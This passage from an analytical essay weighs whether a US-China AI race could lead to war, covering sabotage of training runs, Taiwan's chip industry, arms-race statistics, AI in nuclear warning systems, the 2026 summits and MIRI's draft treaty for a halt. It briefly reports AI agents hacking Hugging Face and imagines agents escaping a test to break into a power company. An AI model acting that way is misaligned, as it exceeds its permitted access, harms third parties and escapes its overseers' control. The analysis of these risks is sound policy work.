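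The first published report in the series covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, in *Infinite Potential*). In the first turn, participants learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked the government for support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the group had to recommend a response to the president.

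Participants disagreed about how much it would matter if China got AGI first. Those who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously participants considered measures that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. The argument from war assumes this link between belief and action, though supporting American companies is a much less extreme step than bombing Chinese ones.

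Some participants were willing to give up part of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. According to Predd and colleagues, these participants emphasised safety risks, while those who played down threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Interest in cooperation in this exercise therefore seems to have come more from concern about the technology than from fear of a Chinese attack. This slightly weakens the hope that the risk of war will persuade people who are not worried about losing control of AI.

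The participants also struggled to judge whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had really done so. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. If officials would have trouble evaluating a company in their own country, they would have much more trouble evaluating a secret Chinese laboratory, and they might have to decide on an attack or a halt without a reliable assessment.

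RAND has run the exercises with people who might one day face these decisions. In May 2026 it held a retreat at Sunnylands, an estate in California, that included a "cyber surprise" exercise. According to Sunnylands (2026), the guests included senior national security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff from both parties, and leaders from several of the most advanced AI laboratories. The retreat was about securing American leadership in AI, so it was not an obvious place to test support for a halt.

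Exercises like these can show what information officials would ask for and which beliefs divide them, but they can't provide a probability of war. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. In Two Moonshots the participants acted only as American advisers, so the exercise could not test whether Chinese leaders would attack or how they would react to an American decision. The format may also favour quick action, because participants have only two hours. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations, by contrast, considered attacking China's nuclear programme on and off for more than a year and a half, and Robert Johnson's analysis had time to calm some of the fear.

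CNAS recommends an exercise to explore when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. That exercise would bear more directly on the finding about monopolies. CNAS also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Players in the exercise should have that option, because a country that expects to copy its rival's AGI has less reason to attack.

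### Attacks that cost much less than war

Patell and Guest point out that writers differ dramatically over how likely a preventive conflict is. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one. Burdette and Demelash's working paper compares the chances of preventive war, while the abstract of the RAND version makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which can include much smaller operations. A government unwilling to bomb an American or Chinese data centre might still try to corrupt a training run.

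Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage of this kind would be relatively easy, and they expect governments to use espionage and covert cyberattacks well before they consider missiles. Mueller adds that threats of retaliation might not prevent such attacks, because the victim of a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination may not be able to prove who was responsible, whereas the attacker is obvious after a large air strike. In terms of the RAND study's variables, a covert attack is less likely than a war to stop a rival's programme, but it would do the attacker so much less harm that it could still be worth trying.

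Suppose a cyberattack would reduce a rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage by only five percentage points. In the example, that reduction is worth 5 per cent of 450, or 22.5. If the attack has a 3 per cent chance of leading to a war with a loss of 400, the expected loss is 12, so the attack is worthwhile. The government might then repeat it. Ten such attacks, each with an independent 3 per cent risk, would have about a 26 per cent chance of causing a war, so leaders could end up at war even if they were right that each attack was unlikely to cause one.

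This is a good reply to anyone who is not worried because war is unlikely. It is weaker if cyberattacks rarely achieve much. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known operations have mostly achieved less strategically than people expected. A few days of lost training would hardly change who won a race. But Sulmeyer thinks the biggest constraint has been a shortage of human experts, and that AI will ease it. AI progress would then make sabotage more effective while also giving governments more reason to attempt it.

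The country with the best AI would probably benefit first, which again makes the leader a likely attacker. It could use its models both to attack a rival's laboratories and to protect its own. A rival only a few months behind might soon be able to do the same, and Root's model of the race ends with both countries sabotaging each other.

Frequent sabotage might make governments more willing to halt, because they would tire of losing expensive training runs. But each would have agents and malware inside the other's laboratories, and might prefer to rely on them instead of admitting inspectors. If a data centre failed during a halt, its owner could suspect the other side of attacking it, even if the cause was an ordinary fault.

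## Taiwan, military crises and arms racing

The United States and China could also go to war without either trying to stop the other's AI programme. Taiwan is the most likely cause. It governs itself, China claims it, and its factories make most of the chips that frontier AI runs on. If fighting started there, automated weapons and AI systems that advise commanders might make it harder to stop.

### Taiwan's chips

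Studies for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity for the most advanced processor chips in 2019 and 69 per cent in 2022. Its share of AI chips has probably been higher, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading American designs. TSMC has begun making some of them in Arizona, so Taiwan's share may have fallen, but no other country could quickly replace its production.

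China had claimed Taiwan for almost forty years before the chipmaker TSMC existed, but chips now affect what each side would lose in a war over the island. Analysts disagree about whether they make such a war less likely. The journalist Craig Addison argued in 2001 that Taiwan had a "silicon shield", because its electronics mattered so much to the world economy that China would hesitate to attack and the United States would want to help defend it. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded.

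Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung are more pessimistic. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they argue that an AI race would worsen tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. They don't explain in detail how this would happen, but Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, describe one possible mechanism. In their model, a country that is catching up may strike first if it depends on strategic imports that its rivals could cut off. Theories of preventive war usually predict that the leading country will attack, but in 1941 Japan, which was catching up and depended on imported oil, attacked the West. Dependence on imported chips could give China a similar motive.

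The oilfields Japan captured could keep producing under a new owner, but Taiwan's chip factories need machines, software and chemicals from the United States, Japan and Europe, which would probably stop supplying them after an invasion. Japan's oil stocks also shrank every month after the American embargo, so waiting weakened Japan, whereas China's chip industry is growing. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and China has not attacked Taiwan since.

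Export controls may still weaken the silicon shield. Suppose that each year American companies get 80 units of new AI computing power from Taiwan and 20 from elsewhere, while Chinese companies make 15 at home and would buy another 20 from Taiwan if the United States allowed it.

| | American supply | Chinese supply | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales allowed, Taiwan producing | 100 | 35 | 2.9 to 1 |
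| Sales banned, Taiwan producing | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Taiwan's production stops | 20 | 15 | 1.3 to 1 |

If the United States allows AI chip sales to China, Chinese companies would lose more than half their supply in a war that stopped Taiwan's production. If it bans them, those companies would lose no AI chips in such a war, and most of the American advantage would disappear. McKinney and Harris's threat might then backfire, because a Chinese leader who cared mainly about the AI race could welcome the destruction of the plants. A leader who cared about the whole Chinese economy would not welcome it, since Chinese factories also buy many ordinary chips from Taiwan.

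Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. On this reasoning, such sales give China slightly more to lose in a war. Supporters of strict controls could answer that controls also slow China's military AI, which may make its leaders less confident that an invasion would succeed.

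A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be a slow way to win an AI race. It would stop shipments of new chips, but American data centres would keep the ones they already had. It would therefore hardly delay a project three months from success, though it would matter more in a race that lasted for years. China might also find a blockade useful in bargaining, because it would leave the chip factories intact and China could lift it in return for chips or political concessions.

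A US president who thought Taiwan's chip factories would decide the AI race would have more reason to defend them. That might deter China, but if it did not, a war over the island would be more likely to involve two nuclear powers. Both effects should weaken as chip production moves to Arizona.

An AI race therefore probably raises the stakes in Taiwan, as Rendall and colleagues believe, though it's not clear that the race makes China more likely to attack. China's decision would probably depend much more on Taiwanese politics and on whether its armed forces expected to win.

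### How AI could make a crisis worse

Rendall and colleagues raise other concerns that apply to any confrontation between the two countries. A race would speed up the development of military AI and the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to make decisions. Leaders might also have to cope with huge amounts of AI-generated data while deciding. Other countries or groups could use AI to spread false information and make a crisis worse.

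Governments would also find it hard to judge who was stronger, so both sides could expect to win. They can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

In the first section's example, two sides disputed a province worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. They could divide it peacefully because both thought the odds were even. If each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects a net gain of 55 from war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. With these losses, two equally confident sides can reach a deal only if each puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent or less.

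A secret advantage can produce the same result. Suppose A plants malware in B's networks that raises A's chance of winning to 95 per cent, while B still believes the odds are even. A now expects 75 from war and B expects 30, which again adds up to more than 100. The obvious way for A to convince B that B would lose is to reveal the malware, but B would then remove it. AI that is good at finding security flaws in networks could make this problem more common.

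Overconfidence is less likely to lead to war when leaders expect the war to be more destructive. If each government expected to lose more than half the value of what was in dispute, both would prefer some way of dividing it to a war, even if both were certain of victory. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous in a conflict that leaders expect to stay small, such as a blockade of Taiwan or a fight over one of its outlying islands.

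Rendall and colleagues doubt whether governments would go to war over AI itself. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States fighting a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless, since training a model moves no troops and kills nobody. This is a good reason to doubt that one country would bomb the other's data centres, but it applies much less to Taiwan, where leaders would be reacting to ships and missiles.

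They also think AI could help keep the peace by giving governments better information, monitoring arms control agreements and avoiding some human errors of judgement. They conclude that AI's overall effect on international relations is very hard to predict.

### AI in nuclear decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes this agreement and an American law with a similar purpose. A senior Trump administration official later said the administration also supported human control, according to Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*.

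The 2024 statement was a political commitment without inspections, and it covered only the final decision to launch. Many systems collect and interpret the information behind that decision. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many other military networks feed into them or could. He expects AI to spread through military networks over the next decade. A president could keep the 2024 promise and still order a launch because of a false warning from an AI system.

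Suppose an AI warning system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the days without one. When the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 1,000, an alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real, so leaders who took "99 per cent accurate" to mean that it was almost certainly real would be badly wrong. But if they were fighting a war over Taiwan and already put the chance of an attack that day at one in ten, the same alarm would, by their estimate, be about 92 per cent likely to be real. A false alarm is therefore most convincing in a crisis, when leaders may also have the least time to check it.

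Some governments may want to automate more than warnings. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also worry that AI short of superintelligence might overlook things people would grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that an AI programmed to treat its opponents as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also trick the AI.

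Experts quoted by Kritik Bakış say that Russia and China already use AI in their command systems and that the United States will think it has to keep up. The 2024 statement does little to relieve this security dilemma, because neither side can see how much the other relies on AI.

An article in AI Frontiers predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon, and its title suggests that people are the greater risk. But the two risks overlap, because a frightened leader acting on bad information from an AI system could start a war without handing any decision over to it.

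### Whether arms races cause wars

If arms races generally lead to war, that would be a reason to stop an AI race even if we didn't know exactly how a war might begin. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Gibler, Rider and Hutchison studied "strategic rivals" from 1816 to 1993. They found that arms races made both military disputes and wars more likely, and found no evidence that arms races deterred either.

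Earlier researchers had mostly started with disputes, meaning confrontations in which states threatened or used force, and asked which ones became wars. That method leaves out any arms race that prevented disputes entirely. Gibler and colleagues avoided this problem by identifying arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed. Only 13 of the 79 wars in the period followed an arms race.

Estimates of the effect's size have varied widely. Michael Wallace began the statistical debate in 1979 with a very strong result. Paul Diehl challenged it in 1983, and Susan Sample re-examined the question in 1997. The table's last row comes from a newer count of confrontations between rivals that follows Gibler and colleagues' approach, though its measure of arms races is provisional.

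| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer count | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's figures were much too high. He split the world wars into many separate cases, and Diehl could not reproduce his measure of an arms race. The difference Diehl found could easily be due to chance. The last two rows are more persuasive. They suggest that a dispute is about 2.5 to 3 times as likely to become a war if an arms race came before it.

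But countries that hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight. Imagine 1,000 pairs of rivals, of which 200 are bitter enemies and 800 are fairly calm. Half of the bitter pairs have an arms race, but only 5 per cent of the calm ones do. Bitter pairs go to war 20 per cent of the time and calm pairs 2 per cent, whether they arm or not. Arming therefore has no effect on war in this example, yet 15 per cent of the pairs with an arms race go to war, compared with 4 per cent of the others. That gap is larger in relative terms than Sample's.

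Gibler and colleagues tried to deal with this by modelling separately how rivals got into disputes and how those disputes became wars. Arms races were still associated with both. This makes it less likely that hostility alone explains the link, but a statistical model can't fully correct for hostility that researchers can't measure well. Rider, Findley and Diehl found in 2011 that arms races were particularly dangerous between rivals with a long record of disputes. Sample found in 2012 that military build-ups also made war more likely between countries that were not rivals.

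These results also may not apply to AI. Researchers usually identify arms races from military spending or the size of armed forces, but private companies pay for most frontier AI. By one estimate, AI makes up only about 1 per cent of the US Defense Department's budget, so the current AI race might not count as an arms race by these measures. Several studies also suggest that the link between arms races and war changed after nuclear weapons arrived in 1945. The results are some reason for concern about an AI race, but they don't show how likely it is to end in war.

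If arms races cause wars, stopping one should make war less likely. But if hostility causes both arms races and wars, the United States and China could stop training new models and be almost as likely to fight as before, unless negotiating the halt also improved relations between them.

### Which dangers a halt would reduce

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by RAND, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak consider several possible causes, including preventive attack, accidents and bad advice from AI systems. They conclude that none is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight limits the damage from mistakes.

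Burdette and Mueller also wrote RAND's work on preventive attack, so the article does not independently support RAND's conclusion that preventive wars are unlikely. A war over Taiwan could still start for other reasons, and AI could make it worse.

A halt on frontier training would help most with the fear that AI will suddenly change the balance of power. A country would be less likely to gain a new opportunity for aggression, and its rival would have less reason to attack first. A halt might also slow the economic upheaval that Burdette and colleagues think could tempt leaders to look for an enemy abroad, though companies could still replace workers with existing models.

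A halt would do much less about AI that reduces the financial cost and casualties of aggression. Drones that find their own targets don't need a frontier model, so armed forces could keep building them in large numbers. They could also adapt existing general-purpose models to military work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI's civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often identical in function. States would not have to distinguish between these uses to enforce an agreement that stopped all frontier training, but they would if the agreement also tried to limit the military use of existing models.

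The effect of a halt on accidents and bad advice is harder to judge. A halt would not remove AI systems already in use, including any in nuclear command, but armed forces would no longer receive a more capable model every few months and would have time to learn how the current ones fail. The roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the risks may change as people gain knowledge and experience of these systems. But a halt might also leave commanders relying on a flawed model whose successor would have made fewer mistakes.

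A halt could help each government estimate the other's strength, since inspectors would give it some idea of the best models its rival could have. But inspectors would be unlikely to find malware hidden in military networks, so both sides could still go into a crisis expecting to win.

China would still claim Taiwan during a halt. Companies would need fewer new chips, although they would still want some to run existing models, so China would gain less by cutting off America's supply. But the United States would also have less reason to defend Taiwan's chip factories, which might make an attack look safer to China. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect would be larger.

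A crisis over Taiwan could also end the halt. Both armed forces would want the best AI they could get, and foreign inspectors would probably have to leave, so each government might assume that the other had started training again. A government that expected a war over the island within a few years might refuse to stop in the first place.

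## What Washington and Beijing believe and have agreed

The argument from war depends on each government fearing that a rival with much better AI could overpower it. A government without that fear may still want to lead in AI for the sake of growth, better weapons or prestige, but none of these would be worth a war between nuclear powers. Officials in Washington and Beijing often talk about AI as a way to compete for such benefits, and much less often suggest that they fear for their country's survival.

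### What American officials say and do

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. It also recommended multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies and the highest defence priority for their supplies. This is probably the clearest official American statement that AGI deserves a wartime effort, but the commission is only an advisory body. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance" in which the winner would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, though a country could lose such a race and still be safe from conquest.

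Trump's own remarks come closer to the idea of a decisive advantage. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, while playing down the need to slow development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The remark is a slogan that doesn't specify what the losers would lose, though taken literally it means they get nothing.

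His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has been more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. He therefore sees Chinese AI as a threat, but hacking with today's models falls far short of overpowering the United States. In the same interview he said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. If the US government expects to stay ahead for years, it has little reason to fear defeat soon.

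American policy fits this more relaxed view. The United States still lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under licence, which would be strange if it thought Chinese AI could end American independence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on more advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, apparently to protect the American lead.

Bessent also said in September that American laboratories could slow their research at any time, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He was arguing that OpenAI's managers were to blame when the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He probably would not have spoken so casually about slowing down if he believed that a few lost months could give China permanent dominance.

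The heads of AI companies sound more worried about China than officials do in public. When Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Officials may share that worry in classified meetings. But disagreements in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise suggest that people in Washington have no settled view of how much it would matter if China reached AGI first.

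### What Chinese leaders say and do

China's main AI plan, which the State Council published in 2017, aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and describes AI as a new focus of international competition. Most of the plan deals with industry, research and public services, though it also covers defence. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, which China could achieve without building the world's most capable model.

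Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and he wanted work on it to be strongly geared to applications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China is not racing to superintelligence.

Some of China's behaviour in 2026 supports him. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up their own chip industry. A country racing to build superintelligence would want every good chip it could get, whereas one planning for the next twenty years might accept slower progress to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Beijing was also courting other countries with open-source AI, and governments don't usually let companies give away something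 they regard as a decisive weapon.

Neither fact is conclusive. Giving models away may be a good strategy for a country that is slightly behind, and Beijing could end it quickly if a Chinese company took the lead. Some Chinese companies are openly aiming higher than the government's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. If the leadership decided to race, it would start with companies that already wanted to and whose models were only months behind the American ones.

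Chinese military writers worry more about falling behind, but mostly on the battlefield. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) described Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), which draws on Chinese defence journals, found that many experts doubted their armed forces could make AI work reliably. These writers worry about losing a war, perhaps over Taiwan, and would do so even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

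The argument depends on a fear that could grow more easily among China's nuclear experts. They have worried for years that American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles could weaken China's ability to retaliate, and they would worry more if they believed AI was improving those weapons. James Fearon thinks such improvements would not end deterrence, but Chinese planners may not want to assume he is right.

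In public, Beijing's main complaint is about access to technology. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial from 12 November, accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. It called for the two countries to cooperate more than they compete, and warned Washington against dividing the world into camps. This sounds like resentment at being held back, which Beijing might also express about cars or solar panels.

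There is little public evidence that either government now sees the other's AI as a threat to its survival. Public evidence is a weaker guide to what they think in private, since a government considering sabotage would be unlikely to announce its reasons. Beliefs can also change quickly, as Chinese leaders' beliefs did during the Soviet threats of 1969.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said he and Xi had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase seems to mean good relations in general, not strategic stability in the nuclear sense. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the visit produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged.

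The two governments agreed in May to start new talks on AI safety. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University's centre for AI governance, says the summit helped put AI on a more pragmatic footing. Former American officials also liked the idea of talks because they thought these could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). China may hope to gain similar insight into the United States. If so, each side will be careful about what it reveals, which will make it harder to get the information a halt would depend on.

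The first session took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* says that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it as part of their trade negotiations. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted protocols for runaway AI agents and for hackers and other non-state groups. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that at those talks the Americans also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

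The leaders then approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text continued to use "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which prints both texts, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not evidence that either government expects AI far better than people at nearly everything.

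The next round was due in November. Bessent said on the 10th that it would take place in Shenzhen, where the two sides would share methods of testing AI and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' summary of his speech. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

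Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific countries. The meeting was very friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." On 20 November, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

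It is unclear whether officials also held their dialogue. Bessent's comments to CNBC were about the leaders' meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as scheduled for November and did not say it had happened. If they did hold it, officials had not announced an agreed testing method or a working alert channel by then.

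The two governments' accounts of what they agreed also differ.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Human control, as described after Shenzhen | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control |

The last difference matters most, because a promise that only one side describes in public is easier for the other to disown. The official Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), describes Xi calling for coordination against AI's security risks and for human control, but does not mention military decisions. China may well have accepted the pledge anyway, since Xi had already made a similar one about nuclear weapons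 to Joe Biden in 2024.

Bessent's wording leaves a lot open too. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Under the second version, an officer could launch a swarm of drones and let them choose their targets. Even the first could allow an officer to approve an AI system's recommendations without checking them.

### How far this is from a halt

The published terms of the September agreement contain no limit on frontier AI and no inspections, and the Shenzhen pledge covers how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it. Both countries could race to superintelligence without breaking any promise they made in 2026.

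The incident channel could help in some crises. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into an American power company. A quick call from Beijing might stop Washington from treating this as the start of an attack. But a government that had ordered the break-in could make the same call, so Washington might learn little from the call alone. Beijing would need to support its account with evidence, such as records of what the agents had done, and companies would be reluctant to give those to a foreign government.

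Stan points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. A breakthrough that suddenly gave one country a large lead might not qualify, because nothing would have gone wrong. Yet according to the argument from war, such a breakthrough is the event most likely to provoke an attack, and the country that made it would have little reason to report it. Abiri also objects that incident reporting works only after something has happened. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would be a bigger step than a hotline, but companies could meet such requirements and continue developing AI.

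Agreeing on testing methods may be more useful in the long run. For example, American and Chinese experts could agree on how to measure a model's ability to find security flaws without showing each other their best models. They would then have a common measure for any later limit.

The Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting such a limit. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements don't strictly rule out a halt between two countries, which would not need a world regulator. But such a halt would need binding limits and probably foreign inspectors,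 and Kratsios would likely object to those too.

Xi's language is warmer, but he has not offered to stop anything either. Supporting "human control" commits him to very little, because a government can believe it controls its AI while making it more powerful. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint action is very difficult because both have also declared how valuable AI is for global competition.

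Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders and meet regularly, which is an advantage. But letting trade negotiators run the dialogue is also risky, because if the trade talks collapsed, the AI talks might stop too, at a time when the two governments would probably need them more. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, before the truce expires.

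The two governments have not seriously discussed a halt they could verify, so it is hard to tell from this whether they would accept one. But they have managed to agree on small things about AI during a trade dispute, which is mildly encouraging.

### Whether warnings create the fear

Washington and Beijing do not seem very afraid of each other's AI. People who want a halt in order to avoid war could try to frighten them into one, but if RAND's study of preventive attack is right, that could make an attack more likely.

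In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could make other countries insecure and start a real one. The commission's 2024 recommendation gives some support to this worry, because its members took AGI's power very seriously and concluded that the United States should build it first.

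The worked example in the first section can show how large the effect might be. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 per cent chance that AI could give a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States is on course to get one, and an 80 per cent chance that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If these chances are independent, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent, which is too low for an attack to be worthwhile even if China expected to lose nothing by it. Now suppose a persuasive expert's warning raises the first figure to 60 per cent. The chance of disaster rises to about 29 per cent, and China would attack if it expected to lose less than about 80 by doing so. It might therefore consider a form of sabotage with small expected losses.

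If the warning led to a halt that China could verify, China might put the chance that the United States was on course for a decisive advantage at only 10 per cent. The overall chance of disaster would then fall to about 5 per cent, lower than before the warning. So the danger lies mainly in the period between persuading governments of the problem and getting them to agree on a solution, and it would last indefinitely if they never agreed.

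Keeping quiet would avoid this danger only if governments stayed unafraid, and a sudden military use of AI, for example, could frighten them overnight. Whether to warn them therefore depends largely on how likely they are to become afraid anyway. If an early warning had a 40 per cent chance of producing a halt, and a 5 per cent chance of war followed if it failed, the total risk of war would be 3 per cent. Without a warning, governments may become afraid later, during a crisis. The chance of a halt might then be only 10 per cent, and the chance of war without one 8 per cent, making the total risk 7.2 per cent. On these invented figures, an early warning is safer if governments have more than about a 42 per cent chance of becoming afraid without it.

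That threshold is sensitive to the chance of a halt. If an early warning had only a 10 per cent chance of producing one, the risk after a warning would be 4.5 per cent, and warning would be safer only if later fear was more than about 62 per cent likely. The chance of a halt could reasonably be put closer to 10 per cent, given how little the two governments have agreed so far. But AI companies talk so much about superintelligence that later fear may well be more than 62 per cent likely too. The case for an early warning therefore looks slightly stronger.

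Leaders' willingness to stop also depends on which danger they are warned about. If they learn that an AI system could escape its makers and harm everyone, each has some reason to want both countries to stop, but if they learn only that the first country to build superintelligence could rule the others, each has a reason to try to be first. The agreements of September 2026 followed weeks of public alarm, much of it about losing control of AI. ABC News mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest over safety, and a colleague's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Other things probably contributed, since the governments had already agreed in May to hold talks. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, too, the people who stressed safety were the most interested in cooperating.

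It might therefore be better to talk to governments more about loss of control and less about decisive advantage, but that carries its own risk. A government that had heard only about accidents might agree to safety tests and a hotline, believe it had dealt with the problem, and not notice that its rival still feared being overpowered. American officials in particular need to know how their talk of dominance may sound in Beijing, because they are the ones who can change it.

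Softer language would not solve the commitment problem, but it could make Chinese leaders a little less sure that the United States intended to threaten them. In the example, if the warning had raised their first figure to 60 per cent and the third then fell from 80 to 40 per cent, China would accept a loss of at most about 15 from an attack, down from about 80.

Another argument for warning governments doesn't depend on these calculations. If a decisive advantage is a real possibility, the companies building frontier AI already know more about it than most officials do. Saying nothing would leave those companies to decide how much risk of war everyone else bears.

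## The draft agreement for a halt, and whether cheating could be caught

The US and Chinese governments have not publicly discussed terms for a halt, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted some. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on how each would work. They mainly fear that superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone, but point out that people who don't share this fear could support a halt for other reasons, such as the risk of war. In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues present the treaty as one way to carry out the ban on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people had called for in a public statement.

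The authors accept that neither government is ready to sign, and they suggest working towards the agreement in stages. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, a secure line between officials. In that stage the two countries would also tell each other every year where their data centres were and how much capacity they had, and give notice of major training runs, but so far they have agreed to nothing close to this kind of disclosure.

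### What the treaty would forbid

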